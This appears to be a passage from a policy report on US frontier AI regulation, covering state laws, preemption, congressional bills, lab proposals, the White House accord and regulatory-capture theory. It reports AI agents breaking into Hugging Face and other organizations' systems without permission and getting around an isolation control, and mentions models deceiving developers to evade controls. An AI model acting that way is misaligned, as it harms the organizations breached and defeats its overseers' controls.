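A broader count of laws that bind model developers comes to at least seven. It adds California's requirements that companies disclose information about their training data and provide ways to detect AI-generated content, a Texas AI law that applies to developers, and Minnesota's nudification ban, which can affect companies whose models generate images. A more generous definition could raise the total further, but it would still be far below the number of bills.

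The three frontier laws are also easy to obey together. A company that reports every critical incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines, and an audit done for Illinois breaks no rule in California. The company would have to send reports to three state offices, but much of the content would be the same. The laws also let developers follow federal rules on incident reporting instead, if Congress or an agency writes rules that are at least as strict.

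These laws pose little risk to small companies. KPMG estimates that only a few developers meet the thresholds today, though the number could grow quickly by 2030. The American Enterprise Institute, which usually favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a fast-changing technology.

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is much stronger for laws on how businesses use AI than for laws on how models are developed. A ten-person company that sells hiring software in 20 states may have to follow different rules on testing for bias, notifying applicants and keeping records, and those rules may not exempt companies with low revenue. But the House draft would override laws on the development of models, so it would leave many of those rules in place. It would give the most relief to a handful of frontier labs, and much less to the small companies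 its supporters say they want to help.

The number of state laws on frontier AI could still grow. If ten more states each required a different audit or defined catastrophic risk differently, complying with all of them would become expensive even for a large lab. Congress would have good reason to set a single standard first, because agreement is easier before each state has built an agency around its own.

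### Can one state govern the country?

Another objection to state laws is that they affect people who never voted for the legislators who passed them. A frontier lab normally trains one model for the whole country and writes one safety framework for it, so a California or Illinois law also affects customers in Texas. KPMG suggests that the three laws could become a "de facto" national standard.

The strength of this objection depends on what the state demands. Texans lose very little if California makes a lab publish its safety plans, and they can read the plans too. But if California could block a release, Texans might lose a useful product because of a decision they had no part in. None of the three laws gives a state that power. Illinois forbids large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but filing the statement meets that requirement.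 The objection would have been stronger against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Federal officials are better placed to judge the most serious risks. Few states employ experts who can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and those experts may need classified information to do it. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested dozens of models. This expertise is a good reason to give a federal office the main responsibility for testing, but it is not a reason for Congress to suspend state disclosure laws before such an office has binding rules to enforce.

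Congress has had plenty of time to write national AI rules. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53, and the US would have had no enforceable law specific to frontier safety when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July. By August, a group of attorneys general had written to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026). They could act within weeks because those laws already existed, though a letter falls far short of a court judgment.

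States can also act too soon. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination before most other states had tried anything similar, and then repealed it. If the law was a mistake, it applied only in Colorado, and the state could undo it without an act of Congress. CSIS similarly argues that the strictest frontier bills failed, the more moderate ones became law, and Congress can now copy what worked.

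### The attorneys general's letter

On 24 September 2026, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress to regulate AI. They wrote that they were already trying to hold frontier labs accountable under state law, but "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). The 26 signers therefore do not think state laws are enough, which weakens the claim that they are only defending their own power.

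They based their case on the Hugging Face attack and on later admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their own agents had taken dangerous and unlawful actions on the open web. In the letter they blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal, which can teach it to take reckless shortcuts. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists what they wanted in any federal law:

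- federal oversight of safety tests and standards, under experts in model safety;
- a government-led response to AI incidents, with public findings;
- company leaders who can make safety decisions without pressure to maximize profit;
- international cooperation to control the pace of AI and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

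The signers called themselves bipartisan, but Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond appears to be the only Republican among those from the 24 states. The November 2025 letter against a moratorium had 36 signers and much broader Republican support. The parties seem to agree more easily on opposing a federal ban on state laws than on asking for a new federal regulator.

A week earlier, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies had sent the Senate a letter with a similar request. The groups asked for mandatory federal standards as a "strong floor", with states free to add stricter ones (ARI, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published the letter, also signed it.

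Federal rules could be a floor, which every lab must meet and states could exceed, or a ceiling, which would replace state rules and leave labs with a single regulator. Developers prefer a ceiling, and some may support strict federal rules only in exchange for one. The Senate negotiators' draft seems to offer such a bargain, and a draft bill from Anthropic that *Politico* published in October would also override some state laws. A ceiling is much riskier for the public if Congress sets weak standards, because states couldn't strengthen them until Congress acted again. An expiry date like the one in the House draft would reduce that risk.

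Democrats' midterm victory has made a simple moratorium on state AI laws less likely, since they will control which bills reach a vote in both chambers. A bargain is still possible, because Republicans can filibuster a bill that doesn't preempt state laws and Trump can veto it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of control, but says a federal standard could follow. New York's law will take effect two days before the new Congress's term begins.

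## What rules for frontier models have been proposed and adopted?

In early December 2026, no federal law required developers of frontier models to test them before release or report dangerous failures. The federal government relied on voluntary measures: testing agreements with individual companies, a program that Trump created by executive order in June, and a safety accord that six companies signed in September. Members of both parties in Congress and the heads of three leading labs had proposed stricter rules.

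Two events in 2026 changed the debate. In April, Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. The administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI until the Mythos scare, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

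Most of the proposals focus on stopping the release of dangerous models, but the harm in the Hugging Face breach came from a model that its developer was still testing.

### What three lab executives want

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI published plans in June and July, each borrowing from an existing regulator. Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies airplanes, and his company set out the details in a longer framework (Anthropic (2026)). Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision.

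In the *Financial Times*, Altman called for a US-led international forum that would set standards and share AI technology with countries and companies that follow them. He modeled it partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). His company, OpenAI, set out its plan for American law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which was published the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan's commentary of the same title (2026).

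| | Amodei and Anthropic | Altman and OpenAI | Hassabis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁵ training operations, if the developer is also large | The "most capable" models, with no number given | Models that reach set scores on benchmarks |
| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator, or a government agency | CAISI and private assessors that it certifies | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
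| Who can stop a release | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Only the developer | At first only the developer, later the standards body |
| After a breach | Report serious incidents to the government within 15 days | Report serious incidents, and notify the victims of a break-in | Help the standards body fix serious flaws found after release |

Anthropic's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but it applies only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A lab can calculate its computing power before it starts training, so it knows whether the rules will apply. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold may have to change. Hassabis's benchmarks avoid that problem and would cover an efficient Chinese model as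 well as an expensive American one. However, nobody could tell whether a model was covered until its developer had trained it, and a model can do damage before then.

In Anthropic's plan, the developer would hire an outside evaluator, who would read its full risk report, question the developer's staff and publish a review. Anthropic admits that companies might choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. In OpenAI's plan, CAISI would do the main tests within a deadline set by law. If CAISI ran out of time or staff, the company could release the model anyway. This protects developers from bureaucratic delays, but it also means Congress could end the reviews by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing the law.

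The methods are also immature. Anthropic says that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". OpenAI says officials have no reliable way to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI would make reviews mandatory only after CAISI has enough experts and equipment. This is sensible if Congress pays for them promptly, but otherwise the reviews would be delayed indefinitely.

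### Who could stop a release?

The three plans differ more than press coverage suggested. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that all three men proposed bodies that could limit access to models they judged too dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint, however, says CAISI should recommend fixes and "not … approve or block deployments". Altman's forum could deny technology to countries that break its rules, which is a different power from blocking OpenAI's next release.

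Amodei's essay goes furthest of the three on this point. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release if a model poses unacceptable risks in any of four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Anthropic's more cautious framework describes several possible designs and says that policymakers could start with a light one. Under one option, the agency could act only if a company had failed to complete the required tests and reports, or if those tests had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act just because its officials disagreed with a favorable evaluation. Under another option, the agency would have to sue.

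Hassabis's plan starts as the mildest but could become the strictest. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, the plan would become a licensing system, and a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could offer it in the United States. Under Anthropic's framework, by contrast, a company could usually release a model unless the government objected.

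Hassabis's rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised his plan, which Altman called "thoughtful" and Musk called "a good starting point" (The Next Web, *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*). Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Critics fear that such rules would entrench the labs that asked for them.

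Altman's forum has the hardest enforcement problem because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data center, whereas inspectors can visit a uranium plant. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argued that governments should accept the labs' offer to help write international standards only if the standards are enforceable and people outside the industry also help write them.

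### Would the plans have covered the July breach?

None of the three original plans clearly covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident includes four cases: theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that physically hurt nobody might not fit any of them. Hassabis mentions only flaws found after release, and OpenAI's June blueprint asked companies to report incidents involving "deployed models".

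OpenAI changed its position after the breach. Writing for the company in September, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that if a developer's models bypass an organization's security and reach protected systems or confidential data, even during development and testing, the developer should have to promptly notify that organization in writing. He also asked Congress for mandatory national rules before it adjourned. OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking responsible then, but the notice rule is specific and would have applied to its own failure.

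### The House bill

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July, a month after their broader draft on preemption. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place more requirements on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years count as large developers, which would also need a public safety plan and a yearly outside audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would face a further assessment by private verifiers that the Commerce Department would license.

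The FRONTIER Act's safety plan and audit requirements would apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and spending tests. A lab that spent $6 billion in three years but sold almost nothing would be exempt, however capable its model. Anthropic's framework would cover that lab because high spending alone is enough. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to train, it would have to go back to Congress to extend the rules to the companies training them.

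The verifiers would decide whether a company had reduced risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose that a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be

$10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion,

and the model would pass. If the chance were 1 in 50, the expected loss would be $200 billion and it would fail. The logic is reasonable, but nobody can currently estimate such a probability accurately enough to tell those two cases apart. In practice the verdict would depend heavily on the verifier's judgment.

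The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Ordinary auditors have less reason to be strict, since they mostly worry about losing the client.

The penalties are also much heavier than the states'. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. For a company with $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $1.67 billion a year, one violation that lasted a full year could cost

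$365 million ÷ $1.67 billion ≈ 22%

of a year's revenue.

The bill would let Commerce suspend a model's development as well as its release in an emergency, after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. Unlike the executives' plans, it also counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so a breach like July's would probably qualify. Trahan said AI safety can't depend on trusting companies to comply voluntarily.

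### The Senate

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Three months later John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model's release. He was working with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Under the bill's duty of care, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). A company could challenge a ban in federal court. Stan reported that the senators were still arguing over who would run the tests and that Klobuchar wanted government experts involved.

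Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that any committee vote would have to wait for the post-election session.

On the same day, Cruz blocked a different bill. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory, by unanimous consent. Any one senator can defeat such a request, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The request was unlikely to work for a bill this contentious, but it let Warner get his colleagues on the record with little effort. Cruz's objection doesn't show how the bill would have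 done in an ordinary vote.

A text that Warner's office posted in July, probably an earlier version of the same bill, would create an AI risk board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines a frontier model by what the model can do, or could do after modification, rather than by the computing power used to build it (U.S. Senate (2026)). That definition could include a small model altered for hacking, though developers might struggle to know in advance whether their models were covered.

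| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Latest known step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Safety plans, audits and licensed verifiers | Text released in July 2026 |
| Senate draft | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Duty of care, with a power to block releases | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner | Mandatory safety reviews | Cruz objected on 29 September 2026 |
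| Secure AI Act | Warner | National Security Agency access 21 days before release | Introduced in 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Energy Department tests before release | Sent to committee in September 2025 |

Warner's Secure AI Act would make the voluntary access in Trump's June order mandatory (King & Spalding, *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*). An older bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The department is a plausible place to test the models because it has supercomputers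 and knowledge of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two senators were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

On one day in October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee also announced a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Lawsuits don't require a new regulator or agreement about tests, but they come after the harm, and a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage.

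Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Members were planning for the new session by December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

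Anthropic's June framework had listed court enforcement as one option and licensing for evaluators as something to explore, so the draft is not a plain reversal of it. But the draft took some of the framework's options that restrict a developer least. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's June position that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal system at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. Anthropic told reporters that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

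There is a fair case for requiring the government to go to court before it blocks a model. Officials might otherwise use the power against a company they dislike, and Anthropic had reason to worry about this because the Pentagon had moved to label it a supply-chain risk that year. But a court hearing would delay the response to an emergency. Under the compromise in Anthropic's June framework, the agency could act at once against an imminent danger, but the restriction would expire unless a judge upheld it.

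The requirement that a danger be "imminent" may cause more trouble than the requirement that a court make the finding. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it is released, but a judge might not consider the danger imminent until someone tries to use the model that way. By then, thousands of people could have downloaded an open-weight model. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "imminent", but it lets the Commerce Department make the finding.

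Licensing evaluators raises a similar question about who has final authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, accepts a role for private evaluators but insists that the government approve them and keep the power to act when they fail. An evaluator without a license has less to lose by approving a dangerous model, so the leaked draft relies heavily on evaluators' reputations in a field that hardly exists yet.

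### Voluntary testing and the June order

CAISI's voluntary agreements with five developers let federal experts examine models before public release, which no state law does. But CAISI cannot delay a release, even if it finds something alarming. OpenAI's blueprint suggests the office still needs permanent legal status, secure funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in early June, built on that approach. Officials were to write a framework for its voluntary 30-day reviews. The administration aimed to have the framework ready by early August, according to OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, but has not published it. Some secrecy is justified, because a list of the exact hacking and weapons tests could help a developer train its model to pass them. That reason hardly applies to the basic rules, such as which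 models qualify for review and what happens when a model does badly.

The government also restricted models without a licensing law. In June, Anthropic briefly had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a Commerce Department order limited foreign access to them, and OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners (SiliconANGLE). Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that the voluntary program had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license.

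The first part of that criticism blames the wrong document, at least for Anthropic, since the Commerce order limited foreign access and the June program was supposed to be voluntary. The second part is stronger. A company can prepare for a strict test if it knows what the test is, and it can appeal a written decision, but it can do neither when officials make up the requirements case by case. A law with published standards might therefore leave developers freer than the informal pressure they already face, contrary to the usual argument against regulation.

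### The White House accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The accord has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, during training as well as after release, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
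- a team inside the company that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. On 3 December the White House gave the companies until 31 December 2026 to form their internal teams and hire their outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so an auditor that starts on time could spend its first month without the standards it is supposed to apply.

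Critics correctly object that the accord names no penalty and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that hires no auditor by the deadline breaks no law. The auditors report to the company's board, and nothing in the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or the public what the auditors find.

The first layer would have done little to prevent the July breach, because OpenAI already had a control meant to isolate the model from the web, and the model got around it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. The second and third layers are more promising, since a skeptical outsider might have found the flaw before the model did. The board committee could also help. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives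 had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Directors who heard such warnings directly could overrule the executives, if they were willing to slow down a product.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, defended the accord as a success in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety because of Trump's leadership. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". Huang made the commercial argument that "Safety is how trust is earned." A lab loses customers if its models seem unreliable, but the market gives it much less reason to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, the victim of a test.

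The best argument for the accord is its speed. The companies had 93 days from the signing to hire auditors, while Illinois won't require audits until 2028. The accord also covers training, the stage at which the July breach happened, and is quicker to revise than a law.

The accord may also be easier to enforce than it looks. California can punish a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so any promise that a company copies from the accord into its framework becomes binding there. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can also sue companies that deceive the public, and signing a public promise with no intention of keeping it might count as deception. The administration has informal leverage too, as its dealings with Anthropic in June showed. But enforcement isn't dependable, because a company could leave the promise out of its framework, and an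 administration that likes a company could choose to do nothing.

Two of the signing companies had already asked for more. Lehane had written three weeks earlier that industry standards should "complement—not replace—mandatory federal safeguards". Amodei, who was by then calling for a slowdown, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The text also acknowledges that laws may eventually be needed. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the industry considers self-regulation sufficient, and Sacks's satisfaction with the accord seems premature.

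### The lawsuit against frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which neither Congress nor the White House would do. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

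Those quotations are awkward for the defendants, but they describe what might happen, and the nonprofits need to show that the companies are breaking the law now. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs generally must also show that they lost money or property. A judge may hesitate to halt an entire industry under a statute written for dishonest merchants, especially while Congress is considering bills on the subject. The suit could still matter if it gets far enough for the nonprofits to demand internal documents, because the public would then learn what safety staff had told the companies.

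## Do safety rules protect the largest AI companies?

When Anthropic or OpenAI asks Congress for binding rules, critics suspect the company of wanting protection from smaller rivals. They call this regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Capture can produce rules so demanding that only the largest companies can obey them, or so weak that they hardly restrain those companies. Most of the public argument is about demanding rules, but judging by the record so far, there is more reason to worry about weak ones.

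### Why a company might want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political influence would ask for rules instead of cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with the existing companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let in a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

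An industry can also use rules against a different industry. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared weight limits across the 48 states and found stricter ones where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed best there. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and roads were good, so the railroads were not the only influence.

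Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and his most famous line "overclaims", according to an otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket. In one of his own examples, regulation favored small companies. When the government rationed imported oil in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler argued that small companies have more weight in politics than in the market. The exemptions for small developers in today's AI laws may have a similar origin.

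Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how a company can profit from a rule it also has to obey. It gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. Suppose a product standard adds $10 per customer to small rivals' costs and $2 to the leader's. If the market price rises by $6, the leader earns $4 more on every customer it keeps. It doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war, and its rivals don't have to go out of business. But the strategy fails if customers can easily go elsewhere, because the price barely rises.

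A rule that applies equally to every company can still burden some more than others. Salop and Scheffman mention an industry-wide wage contract that hurt small companies more than large ones because the small ones relied on labor and the large ones on machines. In AI, a testing mandate would cost little for a lab that already runs the tests.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how rules that benefit companies win political support. Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s and was surprised that some companies feared he might succeed in removing costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars on Sundays because the laws shut down their legal competitors. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass them. In the AI debate, critics compare safety researchers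 to the Baptists and the labs to the bootleggers. The comparison is useful, but the researchers could be right about the risks even if the labs profit from safety rules.

### What a revenue threshold solves

Consider an invented safety law that costs every AI developer $10 million a year. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the cost is

$10 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.02%

of revenue. For a company with $50 million, it is

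$10 million ÷ $50 million = 20%.

The larger company's revenue is realistic. Anthropic's was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). A revenue threshold of $500 million, like California's, would exempt the smaller company and leave the larger one's burden unchanged.

The threshold creates a problem for companies growing toward it. If compliance cost $10 million, a company whose revenue rose from $495 million to $505 million would owe as much in new costs as it gained in revenue. It might prefer to grow more slowly, or to sell itself to a company that already complies. This effect is small so far under the state laws. At Rinehart's highest estimate for New York's paperwork, about $700,000, a company at the threshold would pay 0.14% of its revenue. Outside audits will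 cost more. Congress could make the increase in costs more gradual by phasing in the duties.

A revenue threshold also does little to help open-weight developers inside large companies, such as Amazon, and some duties are harder for them to meet. Once they publish a model's weights, they can't watch for misuse or withdraw the model, as a lab that keeps its weights private can. A rule that required those abilities would in effect ban open release.

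Start-ups that build on a covered model may be exempt from safety rules, but the rules can still delay them. If a review delays the model's release by a month, a start-up that sells a coding tool based on it also waits a month. Meanwhile, the lab's own programmers may already be using the model to improve a competing tool. A review that also applied to internal use would reduce the lab's advantage.

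A start-up that modifies a covered model also needs to know whether it must repeat the tests. The rules could follow US drug law, which since 1984 has let makers of generic drugs rely on the original manufacturer's trials and mainly show that their copy works the same way. Generics have since grown from about a fifth of US prescriptions to about nine in ten. A start-up could likewise rely on the original lab's tests and check only what it had changed.

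### Evidence from other industries

The best measurements of how a rule affects concentration come from Europe's privacy law, the GDPR. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used through 2018 for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors. The data were collected through a connection that appeared to come from France. One week after the law took effect, the use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so the index of vendor concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

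By the end of 2018 both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. The recovery is hard to interpret because vendor use had been growing for years and might have grown further without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and sites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that no one was being fined.

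Start-ups exempt from safety rules could still lose customers to larger companies that seem less risky. In the GDPR study, Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have favored large vendors partly because those vendors seemed to pose less legal risk. A hospital might similarly prefer an AI model that has passed federal tests to one from an exempt start-up that never took them.

Another widely cited result is less reliable. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the arrival of new ones. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and that Apple's store saw no similar drop. Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the time, and more than 116,000 disappeared in a single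 day, well before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes and thought the dates didn't match, but they seem to have missed this purge. The law may still have driven out many apps, but the estimate of a third looks too high.

Rules can protect the public and favor large companies at the same time. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug approval, where large manufacturers can afford the trials more easily than small ones (summarized in Conversable Economist, 2022). He also cites the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were supposed to make banks safer but imposed costs that led many small banks to close or merge. Peltzman's version of the theory is easier to defend than Stigler's because it doesn't require the industry to have designed the rule.

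Regulation can also open a market. For decades AT&T barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its telephone network, arguing that bad equipment could damage the network. The Federal Communications Commission overruled the company in 1968 and introduced a public technical standard in the 1970s. Any manufacturer whose device met the standard could sell it to AT&T's customers, which helped the makers of answering machines and modems. The network did need some protection, but AT&T also supplied the telephones, so it was the wrong party to decide what was safe. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, antitrust law helped in long-distance service, where a court found AT&T liable in 1983 for raising newcomers' costs.

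### The charge against the labs

David Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. He says a federal agency would be a "DMV for AI", with long lines for model approval. Kahn quotes Sacks's summary of the dispute, in which Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to share widely and Sacks's side considers it "too powerful to centralize."

Conservative commentators have made the same charge. Bolt (2026) warned in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* that regulation could cement the dominance of large technology companies. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the consultant Eric Miller argued that Anthropic has the staff to handle complicated rules, while a ten-person start-up does not. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has long argued on behalf of the start-ups it invests in, which it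 calls "little tech". Axios also expected start-ups and open-source developers to find certification much harder than the three leading labs would.

Miller's ten-person start-up is a poor example, because the state laws and the main federal proposals put most of their duties on companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or very large research budgets. The start-up would have to grow much larger before it needed a compliance department. The charge is more plausible for a mid-sized lab about to cross a threshold, or for a small company that depends on free models from a larger one.

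Amodei replied to his critics in August. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier labs while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's abilities. Kahn agreed with him that regulation need not end competition, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant, unlike competing with the frontier labs, doesn't cost billions of dollars.

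Defenders of the labs can also point out that the labs have often opposed regulation. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state AI rules, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) counts Anthropic among that bill's opponents too and contrasts this with the company's support for the weaker SB 53. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 and, after legislators made many of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

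This defense is weaker than it looks, because Stigler's theory predicts that a company will support rules that hurt its rivals and oppose rules that hurt itself. A lab's support for a costly rule that exempts its smaller rivals would be better evidence against the charge. SB 53 partly fits that description, though it doesn't cost a large lab much.

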